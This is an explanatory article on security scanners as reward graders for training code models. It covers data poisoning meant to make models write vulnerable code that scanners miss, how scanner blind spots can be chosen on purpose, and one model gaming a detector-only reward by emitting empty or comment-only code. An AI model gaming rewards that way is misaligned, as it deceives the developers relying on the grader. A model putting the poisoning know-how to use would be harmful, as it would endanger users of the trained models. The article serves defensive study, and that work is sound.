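# Static analyzers and security linters as graders in code-model training, and poisoned data that passes them

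## Code graders, the security gap they leave, and planted training data

Companies that build language models for programming first train them on large collections of text and code. They later use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces code, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded code becomes more likely. Any automated check whose result enters that reward is a grader. The usual grader for code is a test suite, which runs the new code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Test suites mostly cover what the software should do for ordinary users and rarely cover hostile input, so a model can earn full reward for code that works but is open to attack.

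Researchers have proposed closing this gap by adding a vulnerability scanner to the reward. Here, "scanner" means either a static analyzer, which looks for defects in source code without running it, or a security linter, a simple static analyzer that mostly matches code against a list of risky patterns. Scanners miss some vulnerabilities, which matters more if an outsider who knows the scanners can slip material into the training data.

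### How tests train a code model

The standard name for this kind of training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines it as fine-tuning a pretrained language model on rewards from automated checks, which either compare an answer with a known solution or run code against tests. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on an open 106-billion-parameter model, calls it the dominant way to improve a model after pretraining.

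Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, describe the loop that Xiaomi uses for its MiMo models. The model in training, known as the policy, receives a task: a list of requirements, a code repository in its starting state, and an environment in which the code can run. The policy makes 16 separate attempts at the task. Each attempt ends in a set of changes to the repository, and the tests give those changes a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. The training program then computes an "advantage" for each attempt:

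advantage = reward of the attempt − average reward of the group

If 8 of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.5, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.5 and each failing one −0.5. If only 4 pass, the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. In the version that *Ockhamareto* (2026) summarises, a further term keeps the policy from drifting too far from a reference model.

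Only reward differences within a group count, so the policy learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) gives the probability of this. If each of eight attempts passes with probability q, all pass or all fail with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸, which is 43% when q is 0.1. Dong's team discards such groups.

Pass/fail grading also misses differences among the attempts that pass. Dong and colleagues note that one passing attempt may fix the root cause with a small change while another weakens the program's checks on its input, and both receive the same credit. They add a second model that ranks the passing attempts on five criteria: the approach, its precision, the size of the change, side effects, and fit with the conventions of the codebase. Security is not one of the five, although ranking on side effects might catch some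 security problems.

### What passing tests leaves open

Suppose a web shop needs a function that takes a customer's name and returns that customer's orders. One version of the function pastes the name into the text of a database query. Another sends the name separately, as a value that the database never treats as a command. The test creates three customers, asks for the orders of one, and checks that the right rows come back. Both versions pass and earn a reward of 1.

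With the pasted version, however, a visitor can type a "name" that contains query language, and the database will run it. The visitor might obtain every customer's orders. This weakness is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of software weakness types. If eight of sixteen attempts pass the test, and six of those eight paste the name into the query, the update reinforces the six insecure attempts and the two secure ones equally.

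Moya and colleagues call a response that satisfies the check but fails the intended task an "accepted error". The pasted version is an accepted error if the intended task includes security. RLVR maximises the average probability that the check accepts a response, and this probability is the same whether or not the accepted responses are correct.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in six leading coding agents, using 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The agents had to fill in a function, write a file or rebuild part of a repository from a specification that described the functionality but never mentioned security. Hidden functional tests checked whether the result worked, and hidden exploit tests attacked the running program to check for the vulnerability. Between 74% and 91% of solutions worked, depending on the agent, but 72% to 82%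 of the working solutions were insecure. On the SQL injection tasks, only 23.7% of working solutions were secure.

One task from this benchmark is much like the database example. The agents had to rebuild a service that runs a system command using stored settings. All six agents' versions passed the functional tests. Four gave the settings to the operating system as a list of separate arguments, which no shell interprets. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 put the settings into a single command string for a shell to run, which left their services open to command injection.

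Wu's team took every scenario from a project with a known flaw and, for the public vulnerabilities, favoured the harder ones, so the 72% to 82% figures should not be read as the insecure share of all model-written code. Several members of the team also work at Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8-Max was used to help write the tests and specifications and was also one of the models tested, ranking in the middle. Other benchmarks also find high rates of insecure code, though the numbers differ somewhat. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that exploits succeed against around half of the correct programs in BaxBench, a benchmark of web backends, and that most working solutions in SusVibes, a benchmark built from real repositories, are insecure even when the request includes hints about the vulnerability.

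Wu and colleagues also reran four of the agents with one added sentence that asked for secure code. The share of tasks that GPT-5.6-Sol solved with code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other agents gained about 16 points each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained one. So at least three of the models can write safer code than they do unprompted, and training with a better reward might bring that ability out. Even with the added sentence, close to half of GPT-5.6-Sol's working solutions were insecure. Wu's team suggests that training agents to pass tests may be partly to blame for the gap between working and secure code, but they ran no training experiment to check this.

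### A scanner as a second grader

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) proposes giving a lower reward to code that passes its tests but triggers serious scanner findings. Its scanner is Bandit, a security linter for Python that flags constructs such as weak cryptography and unsafe ways of starting other programs. In the web shop example, a scanner that recognised the pasted query would lower the rewards of the six insecure attempts, so the two secure ones would score higher. Experiments are needed to determine whether a policy trained this way learns to write secure code or only code that triggers no warnings.

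Much of the appeal of a scanner is that it applies the same rules to every task, with no new work for each one. An exploit test needs someone to work out an attack for each task. Wu's team used five security experts, and their review of a single scenario took 20 to 45 minutes, on top of the time they spent writing the tests. Training sets are far larger than a benchmark. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a model of the same name, describes more than 10,000 test-graded coding environments across thousands of repositories and nine programming languages. At the pace of Wu's experts, review alone would take roughly 3,300 to 7,500 hours.

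The drawback is that a scanner examines the text and structure of code without running it. It can miss a real vulnerability (a false negative) or raise a false alarm about code that is not vulnerable (a false positive). Recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that the scanner reports, and precision is the share of its warnings that point to real vulnerabilities.

The table below uses invented counts for 100 programs that pass their tests. In this example, 75 are vulnerable, close to the share that Wu's team measured, and no program has more than one vulnerability.

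| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 30 | 5 (false alarms) | 35 |
| No warning | 45 (misses) | 20 | 65 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Recall is 30 out of 75, or 40%, so the miss rate is 60%. Precision is 30 out of 35, or 86%, but a developer who looked only at precision would overrate this scanner. Of the 65 programs without a warning, 45 (69%) are vulnerable, compared with 75% of all the programs scanned.

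Precision also depends on how common vulnerabilities are. If the same scanner ran on 100 programs, only 10 of them vulnerable, it would report 4 of the 10 and raise 18 false alarms on the other 90. Its precision would fall to 18% while its recall stayed at 40%. A precision figure from one collection of code therefore does not carry over to another. Recall depends on which kinds of vulnerability the programs contain, but not on how many of the programs are vulnerable.

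When a scanner's output is used as a training reward, a false alarm lowers the reward for sound code and may teach the policy to avoid a harmless construction. A miss gives vulnerable code the same reward as secure code, which is the mistake an attacker would want the scanner to make.

### Planted training data

To exploit these misses, an attacker needs a way to influence training. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker controls a small fraction of the training data. This is plausible because developers collect code from a vast number of public repositories, and an attacker can publish one and inflate its popularity figures so that collectors pick it up. The planted material, or poison, is meant to make the trained model write vulnerable code for users who ask for nothing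 unusual. In one form of the attack, the model does this only when the request contains a hidden trigger. The other form requires only an ordinary request for the relevant kind of code.

Small amounts of poisoned training data have worked in the past. The review *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) cites an experiment on early code models where less than 3% of the training data was poisoned and as much as 41% of the generated code was vulnerable. Those models were tiny by present standards, so the figure is of historical interest. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) replaced secure examples with vulnerable ones that had the same function and no trigger. All the detection methods it tested, including static analysis, did poorly at separating planted samples from clean ones.

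These attacks act on fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate the examples it receives. In reinforcement learning the policy learns from its own attempts, so poison has to work less directly. Three kinds of training material offer an opening:

- Tasks. Whoever writes a task usually writes its tests too, and so decides what earns a reward. Tests that exercise only ordinary use leave secure and vulnerable solutions level.
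- Repository context. The policy reads the surrounding code as it works and may copy its habits. The evidence for this is mixed. Three of the six agents in Wu's benchmark produced working, secure code more often when they rebuilt a whole section of a repository than when they filled a gap in existing code, and the other three produced it less often.
- Example solutions. Developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning begins. Vulnerable examples at that stage make vulnerable attempts more common later, when the graders start to hand out rewards.

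Outsiders already supply material of this kind. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-3, runs a public hub where companies and individuals contribute training environments. Each environment bundles tasks with a way to score them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the company offered cash bounties for environments and planned to train INTELLECT-3 on contributed ones. Meta and Hugging Face announced a similar hub in *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (Hugging Face, 2025).

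Other pipelines gather tasks automatically. RepoFactory, the system in *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), searches public code hosts and keeps a repository only if all its tests pass in a fresh, isolated container. It also requires a reference solution to earn full reward and the untouched starting files to earn none. These are sensible checks that a task is solvable and that its tests measure something, but a repository with working, vulnerable code could pass them all.

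With a scanner in the reward, the attacker has a harder target. The policy must learn to write code that passes the tests, raises no warning from any scanner in use, and is still vulnerable. Such a flaw is an unflagged vulnerability. How easily an attacker can aim for one depends on what the attacker knows:

- An attacker who knows only that the developer uses scanners has to guess. Some planted code will raise warnings, and the attacker cannot tell in advance which.
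- An attacker who can run the same scanners can check each piece of code before planting it and discard whatever raises a warning. Recall on the planted code is then zero by selection, however good it is on ordinary code, provided that the developer uses the same version and settings.
- An attacker who can read the rules knows why a warning appears and what the tool leaves out, and depends much less on trial and error.

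Developers who use public tools should assume that the attacker can read the rules. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyzer, is free to use and comes with built-in queries, and *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) describes it as open source. A developer can add private rules that the attacker can't see, but the public ones stay readable. Yan and colleagues note that planted code in earlier research had passed several widely used scanners.

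The agents in Wu's benchmark wrote insecure code without being asked to, and the benchmark gives no reason to suspect that their training data was poisoned. An unflagged vulnerability in a model's output is therefore weak evidence of tampering. An attacker who poisons the data can choose which weakness the model writes, in what kind of program, and in a form that the scanner is known to miss. The attacker also knows afterwards what to look for in other people's software. Poisoning and ordinary insecure code need partly different defences, because a model would still write insecure code after its developer removed every planted example.

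## How static analyzers decide that code is vulnerable

A scanner applies rules that people wrote in advance, each describing what one type of vulnerability looks like in code. The simplest rules match a risky pattern in a single line. Others work out the value of a setting, and the most elaborate follow a piece of data from where it enters the program to where it can do harm. In *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026) surveyed 246 static security analyzers from research papers published through 2024. Of these, 169 analyze data flow and 40 match patterns, with some doing both. On average, an analyzer looked for fewer than three types of weakness.

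### Matching risky patterns

Bandit, the Python linter in SecureCodeRL's reward, works mostly by matching patterns. It reads one file at a time, turns it into a syntax tree, which records how the program's statements and expressions nest, and runs a set of small checks on the parts of the tree. Because the tree leaves out spacing and comments, a check can find a function call however the programmer laid it out.

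The simplest check searches code for calls on a list of risky ones. Bandit's list includes calls that load files saved with pickle, a Python library for storing objects, because loading a pickle file from a stranger can run the stranger's code. Bandit flags these calls wherever they appear, so a program that reloads its own saved file gets the same warning as one that loads a stranger's upload.

Bandit's SQL injection rule, *B608*, looks for strings that resemble database queries and are built from parts. Bandit reports a match with low confidence, or medium confidence if the string goes straight into a call that executes it. The report gives the severity, the confidence, the CWE number and the line of code. The rule does not check where the parts come from, so it also flags a safe query that includes a table name hard-coded a few lines earlier. In the bug report *False Positive*, McCowan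 showed the SQL check flagging documentation text that contained many colons. Bandit's developers have since fixed that fault.

Semgrep, a scanner for many programming languages, also matches code against patterns, but it interprets the code more deeply first. It can treat two differently written pieces of code as equivalent, and can recognise a function by its full name when the file uses a shorter one. Users write their own rules in a plain-text format.

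### Checking constant values

Some vulnerabilities consist of a bad value in otherwise normal code, such as an encryption key that is too short. GitHub's *Use of weak cryptographic key*, which documents a CodeQL rule, recommends at least 2,048 bits for RSA and DSA keys and 256 bits for elliptic-curve keys. In OpenStack's *B505*, an older edition of Bandit's documentation, a 768-bit RSA key earns a high-severity warning and a 1,536-bit key a medium one, and the recommended minimum for elliptic-curve keys is only 224 bits. These thresholds are based on human estimates of an attacker's computing power, so developers have to raise them as computers improve.

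Similar rules catch dangerous settings. OpenStack's *bandit.plugins package* includes checks for file permissions that let any user of a machine change a file and for a network address that opens a service to all the machine's networks. GitHub's *CodeQL query help for Python* lists a check for web requests that skip certificate validation, the step that confirms a server's identity.

Programs often store a value such as a key size in a variable and pass the variable to a call, sometimes much later, so the analyzer has to work out what the variable holds by then. Semgrep's *Constant propagation* describes this as tracking whether a variable *must* hold a particular value at a given point. *Data flow analysis*, part of the documentation for the C compiler Clang, describes a method that instead records every value a variable *may* hold. If one branch sets `x` to 5 and the other sets it to 42,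 the analyzer records both values where the branches meet.

Suppose one branch of a program sets a key size to 1,024 bits and the other sets it to 4,096. A rule that warns whenever the key could be short would flag this code, which would be a false alarm if the program could never take the short-key branch. A rule that warns only when the key is certain to be short would miss a real weakness if the program could take that branch. Neither rule can check a key size that the program receives from outside when it runs.

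### Following untrusted data

Taint tracking follows untrusted data through a program to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation unchecked. The place where the data enters is the source, and the dangerous operation is the sink. Tracking stops at a step that makes the data safe, called a sanitizer or barrier.

CodeQL works mainly by tracing how values move through a program. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) explains that CodeQL converts the program into a relational database, then queries the database for one type of vulnerability at a time. Each query lists the relevant sources, sinks and barriers. CodeQL then searches a graph in which each node is a part of the program that carries a value, and each link shows where that value can go next.

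The web shop's insecure function might look like this in Python:

```python
name = request.args.get("name")
condition = "customer = '" + name + "'"
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE " + condition
cursor.execute(query)
```

The analysis proceeds line by line:

1. The first line reads a name from a visitor's web request. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 3* (2024) uses a nearly identical line as an example of an untrusted source. The analyzer marks `name` as tainted.
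2. The second line joins the name to some other text and stores the result in `condition`. Ordinary data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same, so it would stop here. As GitHub's *About data flow analysis* explains, taint tracking adds links for values that derive from a tainted one. `condition` is therefore tainted too.
3. The third line builds the full query from `condition`, which taints `query`.
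4. The fourth line gives `query` to the database to run. The query text is a sink, and the path from the first line to this one contains no barrier, so the analyzer issues a warning.

CodeQL's rule for this case, described in GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, classifies the problem as an error with a security severity of 8.8. The warning shows the source, the sink and a path between them, so a developer can follow how the visitor's text reached the database.

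The usual repair is a parameterized query:

```python
name = request.args.get("name")
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = %s"
cursor.execute(query, (name,))
```

The name is still tainted and still goes to the database, but the query text is now a constant with a placeholder for the name. Tainted data no longer reaches that text, so the warning disappears, and in this case the vulnerability is gone too.

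Bandit would also flag the insecure version, because its third line builds a string that looks like a query. It would do so even if `condition` came from the programmer instead of a visitor. CodeQL would not flag the code in that case, because there would be no untrusted source. Taint tracking avoids this false alarm by using more information about the program, but this also gives it more chances to lose track of tainted data.

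According to Semgrep's *Taint analysis overview*, a rule can name a function as a sanitizer, and the analyzer then treats whatever passes through that function as clean. It does not test whether the function works, so if a bug in the function lets some hostile input through, the analyzer misses the resulting vulnerability.

In a real program, the four lines of the example might be spread over four functions in several files, so an analyzer would have to track data between them. GitHub distinguishes local data flow, within one function, from global data flow, which covers the whole program and takes more time and memory to analyze. Semgrep recommends at least 8 GB of memory per processor core for tracking data across files. A training run that scans millions of attempts would have to repeat this more demanding analysis for each one.

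A warning from taint tracking can be wrong because it is based on a model of the program. Hermann and colleagues give the example of a reported injection on a path that the program can never take. Only 11.8% of the papers in their survey claimed to have found an exploitable vulnerability. The other warnings were not necessarily false, since the figure depends on what researchers chose to report, and many may never have attempted an exploit.

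### Library summaries and lost trails

Most programs call libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. An analyzer usually does not read this code, because it is unavailable or would take too long to read. Instead, the analyzer relies on library summaries, hand-written descriptions of how a call passes data on, such as "the result depends on the first argument".

Suppose the web shop passes each name through a library function that removes extra spaces, then pastes the result into the query. If the analyzer has a summary for that function, it carries the taint from the name to the trimmed copy and still issues its warning. In CodeQL, as Cao and colleagues explain, a call without a summary passes on no taint. The analyzer therefore treats the trimmed copy and the query built from it as clean, even though the visitor's text still reaches the database when the program runs.

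Counting the libraries that have summaries would overstate how much an analyzer covers. Cao's team notes that a summary applies only to particular ways of calling a function and may describe only some of the function's outputs. An analyzer can therefore miss a flow through a library it nominally supports, and an ordinary edit to a program can cause this.

Semgrep treats unknown calls differently. By default, it carries taint from a call's inputs to its output. It would therefore keep tracking the data in the example, but this default can also raise false alarms. If a library call takes a customer's name and returns its length, Semgrep would treat the length as tainted, even though that number cannot carry an injected command. Some calls also move data in other ways, such as copying text from one input into another. Users can describe these movements by writing rules that Semgrep calls propagators.

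Developers who train a model with a scanner in the reward can reduce this problem by writing summaries for the libraries their tasks use most. This takes human work for each library, and the work has to continue because libraries change and the policy may start to use new ones.

### Why every analyzer makes mistakes

Better summaries would prevent many errors, but no analyzer can be right about every program. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers questions about what a program does when it runs, rather than how its text looks. No automatic procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

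No analyzer can classify every program correctly, as the web shop example shows. If the insecure function ran a long calculation unrelated to the database before the query, a visitor could inject a command only if the calculation eventually finished, because otherwise the program would never reach the query. An analyzer that always classified such programs correctly could therefore be used to determine whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every calculation.

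Rice's theorem rules out an analyzer that always gives an answer, never misses a vulnerability and never raises a false alarm. An analyzer can still avoid either misses or false alarms completely. It could do this simply by warning about every program or about none, though it would then be useless. The theorem also sets no minimum error rate for the code that people and models actually write. Some misses have causes unrelated to the theorem, such as a library summary that nobody has written.

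Researchers call an analyzer sound for a type of vulnerability if it never misses an instance of that type. Analyzers usually achieve soundness by assuming the worst wherever they cannot determine what the program will do. This lowers precision, because the worst case often cannot happen.

Suppose that 100 flows of untrusted data pass through library calls without summaries, and that 20 of them are real injections. An analyzer that stops tracking data at such calls raises no false alarms but misses all 20 injections. An analyzer that always keeps tracking finds all 20 but raises 80 false alarms. Any simple rule for tracking only some of the flows will produce results somewhere in between. With a fixed amount of knowledge about the program, reducing false alarms usually means missing more injections. Accurate summaries for the calls could reduce both kinds of error, but writing them takes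 labour.

Users make the same trade-off when they filter warnings. Under Bandit's published rule, the insecure web shop query gets only a low-confidence warning. A team that hides low-confidence warnings to avoid false alarms would also hide the warning about this real vulnerability.

Analyzers whose warnings are read by people have good reason to favour precision, because developers who see too many false alarms may start to ignore the tool. This reason doesn't apply in training, where a program processes every result, although false alarms still lower the reward for secure code. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe CodeQL and Bandit as tools that emphasise precision, and they built their own training detector to favour soundness. For SQL injection, it looks for any path from user input to a database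 call without proper sanitization. Yao's team found a fairly simple analysis sufficient because the generated programs were short and self-contained. Code written by an agent in a large repository would be less so. The detector also uses rules of thumb to recognise sanitization, so its soundness isn't guaranteed.

Few practical tools are fully sound because some language features are very hard to analyze. For example, a program can generate code while it runs, and that code does not exist when the analyzer examines the program. An analyzer that assumed the worst about every such feature would produce far too many warnings. Many researchers therefore accept "soundiness", which means that an analyzer should cover most of a language soundly and deliberately omit a few difficult features, and that its developers should clearly state which ones.

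Semgrep's *Dataflow analysis engine overview* follows this practice in part. It offers no guarantee of soundness, lists several design trade-offs, and tells users to expect both false alarms and misses. The engine considers every potential path through a program, including some that can never happen, which causes some false alarms. Research papers often disclose less. Of the 246 papers Hermann and colleagues examined, 147 discussed no limitations and only 39 measured recall, so most give no indication of how many vulnerabilities their analyzers miss.

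### What the code alone cannot show

Even an analyzer that followed every data flow perfectly would miss some vulnerabilities. The query in the repaired web shop function is safe from injection, but the function returns the orders of whichever customer the visitor names. If any visitor can request any customer's orders, the shop is leaking private data because it lacks authorization, the check that a user has the right to do what they ask.

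An analyzer cannot tell from a function alone whether the function should check who is allowed to see an order. Code without that check would be fine in a tool that only a shop's staff can use, or in a public list of charity orders. It is vulnerable if it shows orders to people who aren't supposed to see them.

Faulty business logic raises the same difficulty. A shop might let a customer apply one discount code five times, or order minus two items and receive a refund. The code contains no dangerous call and no untrusted data in the wrong place. A reviewer would have to know the shop's rules to recognise the flaw.

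Research on analyzers reflects this. Hermann's team grouped the weaknesses targeted by the 246 analyzers into categories. The category that includes injection had 316 entries, while violations of secure design had 13. The comparison is rough because the categories overlap and some contain many more weakness types than others. Access control received more attention, with 24 papers naming it as a security feature. Analyzers in this area often verify that a program checks permissions before it uses a sensitive resource. They can do this once someone has specified which resources are sensitive and which check applies.

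The web shop's developers could write such a specification, requiring every function that reads orders to first confirm that the user is the customer or a member of staff. An analyzer could then look for functions that skip this step. But the rule would not apply to other programs, so for missing authorization and faulty business logic, a scanner largely loses the advantage of needing no new work for each task. A developer with 10,000 training environments would have to specify separately who may do what in each one where access matters.

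## Putting scanner results into the training reward

Yao and colleagues built their detector for REAL, a system that trains code models on test results and static analysis together. The policy writes a program, and REAL computes this reward:

r = a × quality + (1 − a) × share of tests passed

Quality is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 if it finds anything, so a program with one weakness gets the same quality score as a program with five. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the detector's result counts relative to the tests. A program that does not run gets −1 instead. The paper gives no value for a, but a figure caption describes the two signals as averaged, which would imply a = 0.5.

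At that weight, a web shop function that passes every test earns 1 if it sends the customer's name separately from the query, and 0.5 if it pastes the name into the query and the detector flags it.

REAL updates the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). A second network predicts the reward for each task, and programs that earn more than the predicted reward become more likely. The Xiaomi training loop compares rewards with the group average instead.

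### Why the detector favours soundness

Yao's team found CodeQL "unexpectedly ineffective" on one of their two security benchmarks, so they needed a detector that missed fewer vulnerabilities. They also wanted the reward to steer the policy towards code that is easy to reason about. A false alarm in training pushes the policy to write the same function another way, which does little harm if the new version is just as good and the detector can verify that it is safe. For most database queries, that version is a parameterized query, which a security reviewer would recommend anyway.

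False alarms do more harm where safe code has no simple form. Suppose the web shop lets visitors choose which column to sort their orders by. A placeholder can stand for a value in a query but not for a column name, so safe code has to compare the visitor's choice with a list of permitted names. If the detector does not recognise that comparison as a safeguard, it will penalise safe code, and the policy may learn to leave out the sorting feature.

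The detector covers 18 CWE types, including missing authorization. The paper explains the method in detail only for SQL injection, where the source and the sink are clear. It does not explain how the detector identifies which functions need an authorization check.

### What the combined reward changed

Yao's team trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. SafeSQL, one of the two benchmarks, has 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks, all database tasks that GPT-4.1 developed from hand-written examples. The other, SecCodePLT+, has 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks covering 17 CWE types. The table gives the share of test tasks on which the 7B model's program passed all functional tests, the detector, or both.

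| Training reward | SafeSQL: tests | SafeSQL: detector | SafeSQL: both | SecCodePLT+: tests | SecCodePLT+: detector | SecCodePLT+: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65% | 88% | 59% | 30% | 39% | 11% |
| Tests only | 87% | 6% | 4% | 78% | 35% | 29% |
| Detector only | 64% | 100% | 64% | 34% | 84% | 29% |
| Combined | 86% | 100% | 86% | 76% | 83% | 62% |

Training on tests alone made the model better at database tasks but made its code far less secure. Before training, 75 of its 85 SafeSQL programs passed the detector, and afterwards only 5 did. The two smaller models fell to similar levels, so the drop was not a chance result of one run.

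The size of the drop is surprising, because a test that gives the same result for pasted and parameterized queries does not directly favor either. Perhaps pasted queries happened to be correct more often, or they were slightly more common early on and became more so as training reinforced whatever appeared in correct answers. Yao's team does not investigate the cause. On SecCodePLT+, the same kind of training lowered the detector score by only four points, so the damage depends heavily on the tasks.

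The combined reward kept nearly all the functional gain and removed the security loss. On SafeSQL, the original 7B model already scored near the maximum on the detector, and most of the improvement over it came from passing more tests. The 3B model gained more on security, going from 46% to 100% on the detector. On SecCodePLT+, the share of programs passing both checks was more than twice as high with the combined reward as with either reward alone, although the detector still flagged 17% of the programs.

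Fine-tuning the model on correct, secure solutions is an alternative that takes less compute. The 7B model fine-tuned this way passed both checks 73% of the time on SafeSQL and 46% on SecCodePLT+, compared with 86% and 62% with REAL. On SecCodePLT+, the smallest model did better with fine-tuning (46%) than with REAL (40%). Yao's team attributes this to the smallest model's limited ability, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen good programs that the model already sometimes produces.

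On one SafeSQL task, the smallest model learned to fix the security flaw before the logic error. Its first program pasted the user's input into the query and joined two price conditions with "and" where the task required "or". Later in training, it used a parameterized query but kept the wrong condition. By the end, it had corrected the condition and converted the prices to numbers. The detector reward levelled off before the test reward, which makes sense if one standard repair works for almost every database task while each task needs its own query.

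The detector is not sufficient as the only reward. In early runs on another dataset, Yao's team rewarded only quality, and the model learned to produce empty code or only comments. The detector was right to pass this output, because an empty program has no vulnerabilities. The detector-only runs in the table did not collapse this way. On SafeSQL, the 7B model passed almost as many tests as before training, perhaps because the penalty for code that does not run still applied. But the reward did not encourage improvements in the code's function either.

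### Scoring a model with its own grader

The paper's protocol uses the same detector to give the reward and to produce the security scores. Because the test tasks are new to the model, a score of 100% shows that it learned a general way to satisfy the detector. But the score would still be 100% if the model's programs contained many vulnerabilities that the detector missed.

There is some reason for optimism about SafeSQL, because the detector's analysis suits such short programs and the worked example ends in a real repair. The SecCodePLT+ score is harder to interpret because it combines 17 types of weakness, and the detector may be much better at some than at others. A second scanner, exploit tests or a manual review of a sample would have helped. These scores also don't measure how a policy responds when its grader misses something.

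The same problem affects REAL's comparison with security unit tests, because the detector used to score the models was also used to train one set of them. SecCodePLT+ and SafeSQL both include tests that check whether a program is safe, and Yao's team trained a second set of models with these tests in place of the detector. On SecCodePLT+, code from the 7B model trained on security tests passed the detector 47% of the time, against 83% for the model trained on the detector. On SafeSQL, the figures were 89% and 100%. Yao's team concludes that the detector is the better source of reward.

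The detector scored both models, but only one had been trained on its output. The model trained on security tests may have written unsafe code that those tests did not cover, or safe code that raised false alarms. To separate these explanations, the paper would need to report how often each model passed the security tests. The functional scores are fairer evidence because they do not depend on the detector. The detector-trained 7B model passed the functional tests on 76% of SecCodePLT+ tasks, compared with 63% for the one trained on security tests. On SafeSQL the gap was about one point. The detector reward therefore did not reduce functional correctness compared with security tests, but the comparison does not show which reward produced safer code.

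### Weighted sum or hard gate

REAL adds its two scores, so a program can make up for failure on one with success on the other. A hard gate would multiply them instead:

r = quality × share of tests passed

The table compares the two rules, with a set to 0.5 for the sum.

| Program | Weighted sum | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests, no warning | 1 | 1 |
| Passes half the tests, no warning | 0.75 | 0.5 |
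| Passes all tests, warning | 0.5 | 0 |
| Passes no tests, no warning | 0.5 | 0 |
| Passes no tests, warning | 0 | 0 |

When a is 0.5, the sum gives a harmless program that does nothing useful the same reward as a working program with a vulnerability. When a is above 0.5, the useless program gets a higher reward. The gate gives both zero reward, which fits the goal better, since nobody wants to deploy either one.

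With the gate, a false alarm removes the whole reward for secure, working code instead of half of it, which is a serious problem if the detector is tuned to miss less at the expense of more false alarms. The gate also gives a weak model less to learn from. Suppose only programs that pass every test and raise no warning receive a reward of 1, and the policy makes a group of eight attempts at each task. The original 7B model met that standard on 11% of SecCodePLT+ tasks. If each attempt had an 11% chance, all eight would fail in about 39% of groups, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups. For the 0.5B model, which started at under 4%, the figure would be about 74%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which would push both figures higher.

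A weighted sum suits the start of training, when few programs satisfy both graders, and a gate becomes more practical as the policy improves. This conclusion rests on arithmetic. REAL did not test a gate and compared the sum only with each of its parts alone.

*SecureCodeRL* also uses a sum, with a weight of 0.6 on the functional score and 0.4 on the security score from Bandit. To help a weak model get started, it gives partial functional credit: 0.2 for valid Python, rising to 0.4 if the program runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything. The rest comes from passing tests. A program that prints a wrong answer but triggers no warnings therefore scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76, more than the 0.6 for a program that passes every test but gets the worst possible security score.

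Its pilot could not show whether the Bandit term works, because Bandit found nothing to penalise. The policy was a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and each of four variants wrote programs for 20 prompts from programming competitions. Programs that read some numbers and print a result rarely query a database or handle a password, so the security score was 1 every time and could not favour one program over another. The mean combined reward was 0.40 for three variants and 0.41 for the fourth. Nearly all of it came from the security term, although only one program in the whole evaluation passed any tests.

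A benchmark in the same paper shows why a low warning count can mislead. StarCoder2-7B had the best security record of three models, with 99.7% of its programs free of warnings. But only 20% of its programs were valid Python, and Bandit cannot check files with invalid syntax. Only 1.3% of the programs passed all their tests.

### A trained model in place of rules

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* that rule-based scanners make poor training graders for three reasons. Scanners cover a fixed set of weaknesses and languages. Tools such as CodeQL are too slow to run on thousands of attempts at every training step. Many scanners also need code that compiles, while training tasks often ask for a single function. The third objection is weaker for coding agents, which work in complete repositories, but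 the other two still apply.

SecCoderX replaces the scanner with an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to judge code. GPT-4.1 wrote explanations for labelled examples of vulnerable and secure code, and the smaller model learned to imitate them. It then trained on more labelled examples, with a reward for each correct verdict. During policy training, the judge also receives the CWE type that the task's designers expect, so it can check for only that weakness.

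Across four benchmarks, this reward model had an average recall of 81%, compared with 56% for the general-purpose model it started from. Its average precision was 59%, so about four in ten of its warnings were false. On the PrimeVul benchmark, recall was 81% and precision was 50%. If half of the PrimeVul examples were vulnerable, the model also flagged about 80% of the examples that were not vulnerable, which is no better than guessing. Precision was much higher on R2Vul, at 73%, but R2Vul also supplied the examples for the model's last stage of training.

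SecCoderX had no tests for its 24,000 prompts, which a language model wrote to invite particular weaknesses. The reward instead compares each program with the one that the original model wrote for the same prompt:

r = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

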